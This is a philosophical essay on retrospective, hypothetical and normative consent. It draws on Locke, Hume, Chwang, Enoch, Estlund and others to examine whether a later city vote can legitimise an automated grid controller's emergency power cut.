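# Whether people can consent afterwards to an automated decision made in an emergency

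## What does it mean to ask for consent after a decision has been made?

Subsequent consent, also called retrospective or retroactive consent, is agreement that a person gives to an act after it has happened. Many examples come from emergencies. Doctors treat an unconscious patient and talk to her when she wakes. A minister breaks the law in a crisis and afterwards asks parliament for protection. An employee orders urgent repairs without authority, and her employer decides the next day whether to stand by the contract. In an automated decision, a system applying rules or a model fixes the outcome, and no person approves it before it takes effect. Such a system can decide within seconds what happens to a whole city. If most of the city later agrees with the result, whether the decision was the city's own depends on what consent is, who may decide for whom, and exactly what people agreed to.

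The grid case is a simple invented example. A city has one million residents in ten equal districts. During a heatwave, the automated controller of the city's electricity grid cuts power to three districts for six hours, and twelve people there die. According to the controller's own records, a full collapse of the grid would have killed 200. No official approved the decision. A year later, with the controller still running the grid, the city holds a vote on the decision, and 68% vote to approve it.

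All twelve people who died were among the 300,000 who lost power, and they cannot be asked for consent. If the records are right, the whole million benefited.

### Consent as a release from duty

Consent here means releasing someone from a duty they owe you, so that an action that would have wronged you no longer does. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) starts with the example of a traveller who is late for a flight and asks to borrow your car. When you say yes, you release him from his duty to you not to take it.

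Even with your consent, taking your car may still be wrong on the whole if the trip is trivial and your family badly needs the car that week. You can also release people only from duties they owe to you, so you can't consent to the loan of someone else's car unless the owner has authorised you to. Similarly, a resident of the grid city who votes yes may be able to give up her own complaint, but she needs some further authority to give up her neighbour's.

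Some philosophers hold that a person consents simply by deciding to waive her claim. Others hold that she must also communicate the decision, or at least try to. Renzo largely agrees with the first group, but adds that consent works as it should only when the other party is responding to signs of what she has decided. The dispute matters less for a vote than for a kiss, because marking a ballot is clearly an act of communication. But the city learns from a secret ballot only that 68% said yes, not which residents waived which claims against it.

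Renzo argues that people should have this power because it gives them control over their own lives. Without it, anyone who had surgery or let a neighbour in to water the plants would be wronged. The person who asks for consent also benefits, because he can find out what he may do and so avoid doing wrong. This second benefit depends on asking first, but in the grid case the request came a year after the decision.

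Consent has this effect only under certain conditions. The political philosopher A. John Simmons lists five in *Consent* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). The person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent to do so and act voluntarily, and the content must be acceptable: an agreement to become a slave does not bind. In *Disconsents* (2026), the legal scholars Levinson and Pozen treat most of this as a matter of degree. Consent carries less moral weight the more force or threat lies behind it, the greater the imbalance of power, and the less able the person is to change the proposal or choose an alternative. It also carries less weight if the person is poorly informed or less able to use the information. Courts mostly have to rule that consent is either valid or invalid, but two valid consents can differ a good deal in quality.

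Competence is the easiest of these conditions for the grid vote to meet. Information is harder, because the figure of 200 comes from the system whose conduct is in question. Freedom is harder still, because it requires a real option to refuse. A no vote cannot give anyone back the six hours of electricity they lost last summer, and if the city has no other way of running its grid, it cannot switch the controller off either. A voter who says yes because a no vote would change nothing has merely acquiesced, and Levinson and Pozen distinguish mere acquiescence, which they call assent, from valid consent.

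They also distinguish the conditions that make consent meaningful from those that make it feasible. People need time to find one another, understand a proposal and converge on it. When this would take too long, lawmakers sometimes lower the standard for what counts as consent. In other cases they give up on consent and rely on something else, such as a mandate, or a rule that lets one party take now and pay compensation later. Consent is least feasible in an emergency, since nobody can poll a million people while a grid is failing. Asking afterwards has real appeal here, because voters a year later are calmer and can read an inquiry's findings before they answer.

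### Locke, Hume and the consent of the governed

The consent of the governed is the idea that a government's right to rule depends on the agreement of those it rules. Its classic statement is John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), which argues that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so no one can come under another's political power "without his own consent".

Locke knew that a government could not ask everyone about everything. Illness and business keep people away from the assembly, opinions and interests conflict, and a body that needed every member's consent for every act would dissolve at once. In his account, each person instead consents to join the community, and by joining agrees to let the majority decide for everyone. The majority's authority comes from that agreement, so it has none over someone who never joined. This is a demanding condition for the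 grid vote, because the 68% can bind the other 32% only if the 32% had already agreed, in some way, to let votes of this kind settle such matters.

Most people never agree in words to obey a government. Locke argued that anyone who owns land under one, lodges there for a week or merely travels freely on the highway has still tacitly consented to obey its laws. But in his view, a landowner who has consented only tacitly is no longer bound once he gives up the land, and living quietly under the laws does not make anyone a member of the society, which requires an "express promise and compact". Parents also cannot consent for their children. Each person consents separately on coming of age, which he thought was why people don't notice it happening.

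In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, Hume replied that staying is not a choice for someone who cannot leave. His example was a poor peasant or artisan who knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume argued that we might as well say that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep, and would drown the moment he left, consents to the captain's rule by staying on board.

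A less often quoted argument in the essay is more damaging. Hume wrote that a person can tacitly consent only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice, and that most people think they were born owing allegiance. He imagined a usurper who controls a country so tightly for ten or twelve years that nobody even murmurs. Then an army restores the old prince, and the people receive him with joy. They live under and obey both rulers, so if residence is consent, they consented to the usurper they hated just as they did to the prince. Even their welcome does not give the prince his right to rule, since they welcome him because they think he already has it.

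For many of Hume's readers, the best example of government by consent was the English settlement of 1688–89, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Hume pointed out that the majority of seven hundred people had decided for nearly ten million. He did not doubt that most of the ten million willingly accepted the decision afterwards, but he denied that their approval amounted to choice, because nobody had left the matter to them and the new government punished those who refused to submit. The grid city does better in one respect, since it holds a vote and doesn't punish anyone for voting no.

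Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation a government could have, and denied only that governments often have it. He argued that people owe allegiance because society cannot survive without government. They must keep promises for the same sort of reason, so he thought deriving allegiance from a promise gains nothing. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, which Hume Texts Online reproduces, he claimed that almost every government began in usurpation and that "Time alone gives solidity to their right". He thought time does this by making any authority seem reasonable to people. That ought to worry anyone who wants to rely heavily on a vote held after people have lived with the controller for a year.

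Hume's argument shows that living in a country is not evidence of consent to its government, but it does not refute Locke's premise that a free person can be rightfully ruled only with their agreement. Someone can accept both and conclude that governments have less of a right to rule than they claim.

### Justifying a decision and having the right to make it

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, takes a position of this kind. He keeps Locke's requirement but calls Locke's account of tacit consent inadequate, and he separates two questions that he thinks most contemporary philosophers treat as one. The first is whether a state is justified. One justifies a state by answering objections to it, above all the anarchist's, and showing that some achievable kind of state is morally acceptable and better than having none. The second is whether a state is legitimate, which means that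 it has an exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply and to use force if they do not. This right comes from the state's actual dealings with each person. A state either has it or lacks it over any one individual, so it may have the right over you but not over your neighbour.

Simmons compares the state to a business. A firm may be efficient and generous, and may treat its willing clients impeccably, but that doesn't entitle it to sign you up and send you a bill. Similarly, doing someone an unrequested favour doesn't give you the right to order them about. A state therefore needs more than justification to have authority over you, but on Simmons's reading of Locke, justification is still necessary. People cannot bind themselves to immoral arrangements, so their consent to a state can bind them only if that kind of state is justified.

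Simmons also insists that approval alone does not make a state legitimate. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, measure a regime's legitimacy by its subjects' belief in it. Simmons objects that a state could then make itself legitimate through indoctrination, and that many people in history have come to feel obligations towards whoever held irresistible power over them. Free and informed consent, unlike a favourable attitude, is an act, and it seems to be the sort of act that could give another party rights. A vote might express either consent or an attitude, and a ballot with the question "do you approve?" may record only an attitude.

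The main rival view comes from Kant, who argued that rights are not secure outside a state, so everyone has a duty to enter one. For him, the reason the state is justified is also the reason each person is bound to it. John Rawls later held that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens might endorse, whether or not they ever did. Simmons answers that this standard concerns what people ought to choose and ignores what they have chosen. Even if people have a duty to live under some state, that would not explain why they must obey their own.

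The Kantian view is stronger in the case of a power grid. A person can refuse an insurance policy without affecting the insurer's other clients, but a district that refuses to lose power may cause the whole grid to fail. Simmons himself says that people may decline to join an arrangement essential to others' well-being only if it can succeed without them, and cutting demand cannot succeed unless somebody loses power. So the residents of the three districts may well have had a duty to bear a share of the outage, but a further argument is needed to show that this controller had the right to choose them.

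The distinction between justification and legitimacy applies to single decisions as well as to states. Justification means showing that an act was right or reasonable, whoever did it, while legitimacy means the standing of a particular decision-maker to decide for particular people. If the alternative really was 200 deaths, the controller's defenders can go some way toward justifying the cut. They would still have to answer comparative objections, such as that shorter cuts rotated through all ten districts would have killed fewer than twelve people. Even if they succeeded, their argument would be equally good if a mayor, an engineer or a trespasser had made the cut, so it does not establish which of them had the right to make it.

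### What the vote is about, and what a yes might do

In "68% vote to approve it", the word "it" is ambiguous. The vote might be about the six-hour cut to three districts on one day. It might be about the earlier choice, by whoever put the controller in charge, to let it make such decisions without a person's approval. Or it might be about whether the controller should keep running the grid.

A person can approve of the cut, the installation of the controller or its continued use without approving of the others. One resident thinks the cut was right but the installation was reckless, because the controller happened to choose well and nobody should have risked the city on that. Her brother thinks installing it was sensible, since no official could have acted in time, but that it chose the wrong districts. Their neighbour objects to both the cut and the installation but would keep the controller,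 because replacing it would take years. A single yes-or-no question can't record these differences. A vote also can't change the cut or the act of installing the controller, because both are over, although the effects of the installation continue. Refusing consent has its ordinary meaning, telling someone to stop, only when the question is about continued use.

Even a voter who knows exactly what she is voting on may mean different things by "yes." She may want to release the city from its duty to her, so that the cut was permissible and the city did her no wrong. That would be consent in the strict sense, and holding the vote after the cut casts more doubt on it than on anything else she might mean.

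A person asked to consent afterwards may want to adopt the act as her own. Lawyers call this ratification when someone else acted in her name without authority. If she meets the law's conditions, the act is legally hers from the time it was done. Ratification settles whose act it was, but it doesn't make a foolish act, such as signing a bad contract, any wiser.

Or she may want to excuse those responsible. Legislatures do something similar when they grant indemnity, which protects an official from liability for an unlawful act without declaring the act lawful. Between individuals, the closest equivalent is forgiveness, which Renzo contrasts with consent using a scene from *Les Misérables*. Jean Valjean steals a bishop's silver, and the bishop tells the gendarmes it was a gift. But the bishop had no chance to prevent the theft from wronging him, so he can only suffer the wrong and forgive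 it. Forgiveness presupposes a wrong, and consent means that in this respect there was none, so a voter cannot coherently both forgive and consent to a breach of the same duty. There must also be someone to excuse, and since no official approved the cut, the most likely candidates are the people who put the controller in charge.

Finally, she may want residents to let the controller decide again in the next heatwave. Their agreement would apply only to its continued use. If they can later withdraw that agreement, and doing so actually stops the controller, it is continuing consent, meaning agreement to an arrangement still in force.

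We can't tell from the 68% total which of these the voters had in mind. A widow in one of the three districts could vote to keep the controller and still sue the city over the cut without contradicting herself.

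## Can a person consent to an act that is already over?

Philosophers first argued about subsequent consent in a debate over paternalism, which means interfering with someone for her own good. A parent who takes a frightened six-year-old to the dentist acts without the child's agreement, and often despite a loud refusal. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), suggested that such a parent relies on "future-oriented consent", meaning what the child will come to welcome. He described the interference as a wager that the child will one day recognise its wisdom. Dworkin gave the idea only a few sentences and applied it only to parents and children.

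Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extended it to adults and based her theory on actual consent. In her view, consent can justify the interference if the person explicitly gives it beforehand or afterwards, or is disposed to give it once asked or told a relevant fact. Her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), had already made exceptions for consent that the person interfering got by "warping" the other's preferences, and for consent given only because of missing relevant information or a logical error. People who are merely disposed to consent may never say anything, so that part of Carter's condition comes close to hypothetical consent. Explicit consent given afterwards is more puzzling, because it comes too late to affect what happened.

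Critics attacked the idea of subsequent consent for decades, and Eric Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, admitted that most philosophers considered it "dead in the water". He wanted to revive it because it might justify acts such as emergency research without appealing to paternalism or to what people would have agreed to. He used the same strategy against each objection. Everybody accepts that prior consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, so an objection that applies equally to prior consent can't be a reason for rejecting only later consent.

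Chwang starts with an easy case. Peter Gardner had pointed out that adults remember their childhoods too fondly and think little of the pains of the young, so they may approve too readily of what their parents did to them. Chwang answers that people can also be too optimistic about the future, and agree to things without thinking about the drawbacks. In both cases the problem is that they are ignoring relevant facts, and we should be wary of any agreement they give while doing so.

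### Consent as "not minding"

Donald Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, thought that consenting to a past act made no sense. A person who can give up a right keeps it until she does so. If she still had the right when someone interfered with her on Monday, it is hard to see how consenting on Tuesday could mean that she lacked it on Monday. In a passage that Chwang quotes, Van De Veer called this "surpassingly mysterious" and wondered whether it required causes to work backwards in time.

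Chwang thinks the mystery comes partly from a mistake about what people express when they say yes afterwards. Dworkin wrote of welcoming, Carter wrote of approval, and the critic Tziporah Kasachkoff took the proposal to be about gratitude. All of these involve wanting the act to have happened, but consent does not. For example, you can agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to eat at your own.

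You can also be glad that something happened without consenting to it. In Van De Veer's example, a gang knocks a traveller unconscious and he misses his plane, which then explodes and kills everyone on board. He is glad he missed it, but he can still say that the gang wronged him. In Chwang's example, a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You may be delighted when you find out and still want the prankster to pay for your ruined belongings.

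According to Chwang, the attitude behind consent is that of not minding the act. A person who doesn't mind has considered what the other did and decided not to press charges or seek compensation, though she may still wish it had never happened. If she hasn't considered it, she has no attitude towards it, which is different from not minding. Chwang gives the example of a graduate student who cited a draft of Chwang's paper in a dissertation and then asked permission. Chwang had no desire for the citation but didn't mind it, and said so. He argues that this same attitude gives prior consent its force, and that there is nothing mysterious about having it after the act. He suggests that later consent may simply be forgiveness, though he doesn't insist on it.

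This shows that people can have the right attitude after the act. But Van De Veer asked how an attitude on Tuesday could change what someone was allowed to do on Monday, and Chwang's account of the attitude doesn't answer that question. An attitude formed afterwards may be just as sincere as one formed beforehand and still not make the act permissible.

### Chance and the unsafe bridge

Someone who interferes with another person in the hope of later consent may never get it. Van De Veer pointed out in a later book that lightning or, more likely, a car might kill the other person first. He thought it odd that such accidents should determine whether an act was permissible.

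Chwang replies that critics judge prior consent by what the agent had reason to expect, but later consent by how things turn out. These standards can give different verdicts. If someone saves a drowning child who grows up to be the next Hitler, the rescue was wrong judged by its results, even though the rescuer had good reason to expect otherwise and so acted rightly by the other standard. Accidents can also affect prior consent if we judge by results, because a malicious colleague might convince a surgeon that her patient has agreed to an operation when he has refused it. If we judge by expectations, the surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did someone who had excellent reason to expect later consent from a person who then died in a lightning strike.

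The comparison leaves out a difference. When the surgeon operates, her patient has already answered, and she could learn his answer by asking him again. With later consent, nobody can check the answer because the person has not yet given it. Chwang accepts that later consent may be much less certain in practice, but he thinks this only means that expectations of it will often be too weak to act on.

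Chwang takes an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* in which there is a strong expectation of later consent. A public officer sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill held that the officer may seize the man and turn him back. Chwang thinks later consent explains this well, since the officer can be fairly sure that the man won't mind. But Mill had a simpler explanation, that stopping the man doesn't really infringe his liberty because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

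The man might instead be furious. According to Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, his condemnation doesn't make the officer's act wrong, provided the officer didn't know he would object, but it does mean that seizing him again would be wrong. That seems right, and it suggests that the man's answer determines what the officer may do next but doesn't affect whether the officer was right to seize him the first time.

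If we judge by expectations, the authority to act comes from the justified expectation of consent, and consent itself gives no authority, whether it comes before or after the act. Chwang accepts this surprising consequence. The grid vote could then serve only as evidence of what someone might reasonably have expected a year earlier. If we judge by results, a resident's later consent can matter, but nobody could know until the vote whether the cut had wronged her. Chwang compares this to a bank loan, which a person can get today on the basis of future repayment. The comparison doesn't help Chwang, because a borrower who later defaults has still received the loan.

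In his example, lightning happens to kill the subject, but in the grid case the power cut itself may have killed the twelve people who can never answer.

### Changes of mind and manufactured agreement

Kasachkoff asked what we should say about a person who becomes grateful for an interference and then comes to regret it. Chwang replies that people also change their minds repeatedly before an act, and that their latest decision isn't always the one to follow. A patient might refuse an operation while sober, then agree to it while drunk. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, proposed that the most voluntary decision should count, and that the earlier one might prevail if two are equally voluntary. Chwang finds this reasonable but doubts that it works in every case.

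Chwang applies the same thought to brainwashing. If a scientist brainwashes bystanders into agreeing with what he has done to them, the opinion they held before the brainwashing should count for more. Children who grow up in a cult are a harder case because they never had an earlier opinion. For them, Chwang looks at how they came to agree. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas the man at the bridge makes up his own mind about what the officer did. Chwang adds that brainwashing would also invalidate consent given before the act.

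Seeking consent after interfering with someone gives a person more opportunities to influence the answer than asking beforehand, because he has already changed her circumstances, and perhaps also what she knows and wants. The danger is greater when an automated system made the decision, is still running, and can shape what people think of that decision.

Chwang's argument that timing makes no difference also implies that a late refusal should count as much as late consent. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation, it goes exactly as the surgeon said it would, and two years later the patient decides that she minds the scar. Few people would conclude that the surgeon had operated without consent. Chwang says that a conscientious person should consider whether the subject will mind afterwards as well as beforehand, and that this extra burden is appropriate. But the surgeon needs to know whether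 she has permission when she operates, and she could never know this if the patient could cancel it years later.

### When the person refused at the time

The most serious objection concerns rape. Suppose Don Juan has sex with women who refuse him, knowing they will change their minds afterwards. If later consent is valid, he seems to do nothing wrong.

Chwang first replies that we probably imagine the women welcoming what happened, not merely not minding it. If a woman didn't welcome it but truly didn't mind, he writes, "arguably Don Juan was permitted after all". That is a very unattractive conclusion, but his argument doesn't depend on it. In his main reply, he grants that Don Juan commits rape and explains this by special rules for sex. If a woman agrees to sex in advance but refuses when the time comes, a man who goes ahead rapes her, yet nobody infers that prior consent is worthless.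 When an act is so intimate, refusal at the time often outweighs agreement at another time. Chwang thinks a person who backs out of selling his Beatles albums for $50 deserves less protection.

However, refusal has this kind of force well outside sex, as Tom Dougherty shows in *Fickle Consent* with two everyday cases. Alfred has asked a friend to pierce his ear, but on the day he loses his nerve and says no. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve and will later say that the piercing would have been fine. Bethany has withdrawn her permission for a man to cross her lawn because she mistakenly thinks he took her garden gnome. He has proof of who took it, so he knows that she too will later say that crossing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to pierce the ear or cross the lawn.

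Without assuming that later consent is possible, Dougherty argues that, outside binding contracts, a person's refusal at the time outweighs her consent at any other time, as long as she is in a suitable state of mind. Other considerations can outweigh the refusal, so someone fleeing a violent mob may run across Bethany's lawn even if she refuses. The danger makes crossing permissible, whatever Bethany thinks of it later.

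Angela Sun's *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (2025) begins with a video that went viral in 2013, in which a woman on a canyon-swinging trip repeatedly tells her boyfriend not to push her off the cliff, and he pushes her. She later explained that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and said she was glad he had done it. Sun holds that he still wronged her.

Sun tests Chwang's account with an invented case. A man needs surgery on a broken nose and tells the surgeon not to do any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is good at predicting what patients will like, does it anyway. The man loves his new nose and doesn't press charges, but Sun thinks it obvious that the surgeon seriously wronged him. In a second version, the man wakes up upset and stops minding only after several years. On Chwang's account, the surgeon would then turn out to have done nothing wrong, which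 she finds implausible.

Chwang could answer that the man's refusal outweighs his later attitude. But if he applies this to the cases about noses and lawns as well as those about sex, later consent can matter only where nobody refused. It could still matter in many emergencies, including the grid case, where no resident of the three districts had a chance to refuse the cut.

### What a later yes can release someone from

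Even if nobody refused, saying yes afterwards may not count as consent to the act. Kasachkoff argued that if someone steals your property, your later approval doesn't turn the theft into borrowing. Feinberg thought that what people call subsequent consent is more like forgiveness or approval.

Martin Gunderson's *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (2008) explains why the timing of consent matters. A patient's right not to be treated without her consent protects her from other people, including those with good arguments about the general welfare, and lets her decide when to lift that protection. Gunderson argues that the right would give her "scant protection" if everyone had to wait and see whether she would later waive it. A doctor could always treat her first and claim that the matter was still open.

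A later yes might express gratitude, a waiver or forgiveness. Suppose that your neighbour breaks your kitchen window to put out a fire while you are away. You may be grateful to her because she saved the house. You may tell her not to pay for the glass, which is a waiver. If you think she should have phoned you first, you may forgive her for not doing so. You can do any of these without the others. For example, you might be grateful and still send her the bill. You can also waive the cost without thinking that she did anything wrong, so a waiver isn't the same as forgiveness. John K. Davis, who gave later consent a brief and limited defence in 2004, denied that later consent was the same as forgiveness, and Gunderson agrees.

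But none of these gave your neighbour permission to break the window. She would have had permission if you had answered the phone and told her to go ahead. Perhaps she didn't need it, because the fire was reason enough. In that case, your saying yes afterwards did not help to make her act right.

Chwang's "not minding", with its promise not to seek compensation, looks much more like a waiver than permission. When you tell your neighbour not to pay for the window, you release her from a duty she has now, so she does you no wrong by keeping her money. You are consenting in the strict sense, but to her not paying, which is still in the future. Her duty not to break your window without permission applied on the day of the fire, and by the time you came home she had either complied with it or not. So Chwang is right that a late yes can change what people owe each other, but it can't change whether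 someone had permission at the time, as Van De Veer correctly says.

### Gambling on a yes

Even if Chwang is right that a later yes can make an act permissible, a doctor who relies on this when she could have asked first may still deserve blame. She can only guess what her patient will say, and if she guesses wrong, she has treated him as someone whose decisions don't count. If he does say yes, she has been lucky, like a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. The driver still exposed other people to a risk that he had no good reason to impose.

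This argument is much weaker in an emergency, because it depends on her having had a chance to ask. If the patient arrives unconscious and bleeding, she can't find out what he wants, and waiting may kill him. Acting on her best guess is then the most respectful thing she can do. Researchers who enrol emergency patients in trials and ask for their consent afterwards cite the same difficulty to justify it.

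In the grid case, heatwaves were not new, so whoever put the controller in charge could have asked residents beforehand how it should share out a shortage. The emergency explains why nobody asked on the day. But if nobody asked in the months or years before it, that was a choice, and those responsible may deserve blame for it even if most residents later say yes.

### Early and late consent in the criminal law

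Criminal courts seldom deal with consent given before or after an act, but when they do, they treat the two very differently. Jonathan Witmer-Rich's *It's Good to be Autonomous* (2011) explains that under American and British law, people can consent in advance but can normally change their minds until the last moment.

Courts hold a person to her earlier consent in only two kinds of case. In the first, she expected to be less competent later, like Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. A modern equivalent is an alcoholic who tells a friend to take away her car keys if she has more than a few drinks. The second kind includes secured loans. A borrower who agreed that the lender could repossess her car can't make the repossession a theft by objecting on the day. Courts also once held that a wife consented irrevocably to sex by marrying, but American courts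 have abandoned that doctrine, and the House of Lords rejected it for England in 1991.

Consent given after an act is almost never a defence. A Vermont court said in 1860 that a woman's agreement afterwards had never excused a completed rape. But an English statute of 1285 defined the crime as ravishing a woman who assented neither before nor after, so later assent may once have mattered in law.

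The nearest thing to a modern exception is *Holsey v. State*, a Georgia case from 1908. Holsey rode another man's mule without permission. The owner let him choose between a whipping and paying for the animal. He paid, and the state prosecuted him anyway. The appeal court reversed his conviction because the owner had acquiesced before the prosecution began. But it limited its ruling to offences that concern only private property and involve no crime against society.

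Witmer-Rich asks which of three theories of why consent matters would produce this pattern. Mill held that people are the best judges of their own interests. If that were the only reason consent matters, courts should give late consent a great deal of weight, because people can judge an act better afterwards, just as they can judge a film better after seeing it. Feinberg held that each person is sovereign over her own life. This explains why late consent is no defence, since by then the person can't decide anything about the act. But a sovereign person should also be free to bind herself irrevocably in advance, and courts seldom allow that. Joseph Raz held that running one's own life is part of living well, and that the state should promote it. Witmer-Rich argues that Raz's view fits both parts of the law, because it gives the state a reason to stop people signing away their future choices,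 and because late consent can't give anyone back control over what has already happened.

Criminal law is an imperfect guide to what people can permit each other to do. Crimes are offences against the community as well as the victim, so the victim can't settle the matter alone afterwards. Courts also have a practical reason to ignore late consent, since accepting it would give defendants an incentive to pressure their victims. Still, the comparison of theories helps with the grid vote. A year later, a resident may be an excellent judge of whether the cut was good for her, but it is too late to give her control over whether it happened.

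### What one resident could grant

A woman in one of the three districts who lost power for six hours and had to throw away everything in her freezer might, a year later, be content with what happened. She can tell the city that she doesn't want compensation for the food or an apology, and the city then owes her neither. She can forgive anyone she thinks was at fault. She can also say that the cut was good for her overall, although whether it was depends on whether the controller's figure of 200 deaths is right. Or she may be glad of the cut and still bill the city for the food, just as the traveller who missed his plane could still make a claim against the gang.

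She can't make it true afterwards that anyone had her permission when the power went off. Her position also isn't quite the same as that of the man at the bridge. The officer seized him for his own sake, but the controller cut off her district for the sake of the whole city, and Carter's theory was only about interfering with people for their own good. If a collapse would have left her without power too, she partly benefited from the cut. Otherwise, she lost power so that other people could keep theirs, and being content with that afterwards doesn't mean anyone was entitled to impose it on her.

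Her yes also leaves untouched whatever the city owes the man next door, who lost his father in the heat that afternoon.

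## Can the fact that people would have agreed stand in for their agreement?

A patient arrives at an emergency room unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent to give one, but she can't give it. Most people think the doctors may go ahead anyway, and the natural explanation is that she would have agreed if she had been conscious. This is hypothetical consent, which a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions. It doesn't come too late, as later consent does, because it was already true or false before the transfusion that she would have agreed. If the residents of the three districts would have accepted the power cut had anyone been able to ask them, perhaps the city had something as good as their permission that afternoon.

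The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about paternalism) made the best-known objection in 1973, in a criticism of John Rawls. Rawls had defended principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains why the same seems true of consent. Consent is a power, and a power has its effect only when someone uses it, not when they merely would have used it.

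A second objection is that the imagined agreement adds nothing to the justification. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live and cares about certain people and projects. Those already look like good enough reasons for the doctors to treat her. If the treatment is permissible because she would have agreed, and she would have agreed because of those reasons, then it is permissible because of those reasons. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument. In the grid case, residents would presumably have agreed because the cut prevented 200 deaths. The controller's defenders can then appeal directly to the prevention of those deaths, which may help to justify the cut but doesn't give anyone the standing to order it.

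The two objections are stronger together. Hypothetical consent can't matter as an exercise of a person's will, because she never made a choice. If it matters because it reflects her reasons, we can appeal to those reasons directly.

### When an imagined yes matters

Enoch thinks the objections go too far, and he compares the first patient with a second who is also unconscious and needs the same transfusion. The second patient is a Christian Scientist who is firmly committed to refusing it on religious grounds. Neither patient has consented, and we can suppose that survival would be equally good for both. Treating the second still seems more troubling, and the obvious difference is that only the first would have agreed.

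He answers the Transitivity Argument with a comparison to chemistry. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biologist explains an effect by a substance's solubility, the solubility still explains it even though one of those structures is responsible, because any of the others would have produced the same effect. Similarly, the first patient might have said yes because she feared death, because she always obeys doctors or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctors may treat her whatever her reason would have been, then what matters is that she would have said yes.

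This answer works for conditions such as "if she had been conscious" or, for Mill's man at the unsafe bridge, "if he had known". Enoch admits that it works less well for "if he had been rational", because asking what a rational person would accept may be the same as asking what there is good reason to accept. If a city says any rational resident would have agreed to the cut, it may only be repeating that the cut was a good idea.

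Enoch says that whether Dworkin's objection succeeds depends on why we want actual consent. We want water to quench our thirst, and hypothetical water can't do that. But we want consent for at least two reasons, both of which people call autonomy. One is that people should be able to live by their deepest commitments, which Enoch calls nonalienation. The other is sovereignty, which means having the last word on certain matters. His example of sovereignty is a daughter who won't pass her father the salt because she worries about his health. The father has no deep commitment to salt, but what he puts on his dinner is up to him. If he insists, she can't justify refusing by saying that he would have decided differently under other conditions.

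Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, but what a patient would have said doesn't always settle whether doctors may treat him. Suppose a third unconscious patient is terrified of needles and would have refused the transfusion out of fear. He sees the fear as something to overcome, whereas the Christian Scientist identifies with her faith and wants it to guide her actions. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the frightened patient even though he would have refused, but that treating the Christian Scientist would be a kind of assault on her self. So we should imagine conditions in which a person's answer would reflect the commitments she endorses rather than impulses she doesn't.

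One could reply that only the commitments matter here, not the hypothetical consent. Enoch tries to separate the two with a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who is as devout as the steadfast believer but would have given in and asked for the blood. If his case seems different both from the steadfast believer's and from that of someone with no religious objection, then both his commitment and his hypothetical consent must count for something. Enoch isn't sure what to say about this case, so the evidence that hypothetical consent matters separately is thin. He doesn't mind much, because he thinks the commitments give defenders of hypothetical consent most of what they wanted.

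In politics, he thinks sovereignty is central. A government that acted in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship if the people had no say. He therefore calls hypothetical-consent accounts of political authority "hopeless", which is a problem for anyone who wants to apply them to the grid case. Few residents have commitments about electricity comparable to the Christian Scientist's about blood, so the cut probably alienated hardly anyone, but the residents had no say in it. During the few seconds in which the grid was failing, they were in much the same position as the unconscious patient, but someone could have asked them long before that.

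### When refusing would have been wrong

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2005) asks what people would have been wrong to refuse, which may differ from what they would actually have accepted. Everyone agrees that consent can be void, for example if someone gives it under duress. But people who think that all authority needs consent let any refusal block it, however bad the refusal is. Estlund suggests that refusals can be void too. If it would be wrong to refuse to accept someone's authority, then in some cases you are under that authority just as if you had agreed. He calls this normative consent.

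In Estlund's main example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says. Joe refuses, and Estlund assumes we will agree that he is wrong to. If authority always needs consent, Joe has escaped hers because, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund finds this implausible and concludes that Joe has to obey her anyway.

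Estlund uses "authority" to mean the moral power to require people to do things by telling them to. Suppose the flight attendant orders Joe to fetch bandages from the wreckage, and Joe correctly thinks it would be wiser to find drinking water first. Unless the stakes are unusually high, he should still fetch the bandages. He has this duty even though she is mistaken, so it must come from her order and not from the quality of her advice.

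Most people never get the chance to accept or refuse a government's authority. Estlund argues that this makes no difference if refusing would have been wrong, because a wrongful refusal is void. They would have been bound whichever answer they gave, so not asking them did not take away a choice that would have had any effect.

However, not every wrongful refusal is void. Someone who promised to be sexually available to a spouse may act wrongly by always refusing, but the refusal still makes sex impermissible. If you have often borrowed a friend's car, it may be wrong not to lend him yours for a trip to the cinema, but he still may not take it without your consent. By contrast, if your roommate never lets you play your stereo, after a while you may play it without his consent. Estlund doesn't claim to know the general rule, but he notes that voiding the refusals about sex and the car would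 let someone interfere with another person's body or property, whereas voiding a refusal of authority only gives the person who refused a duty to obey.

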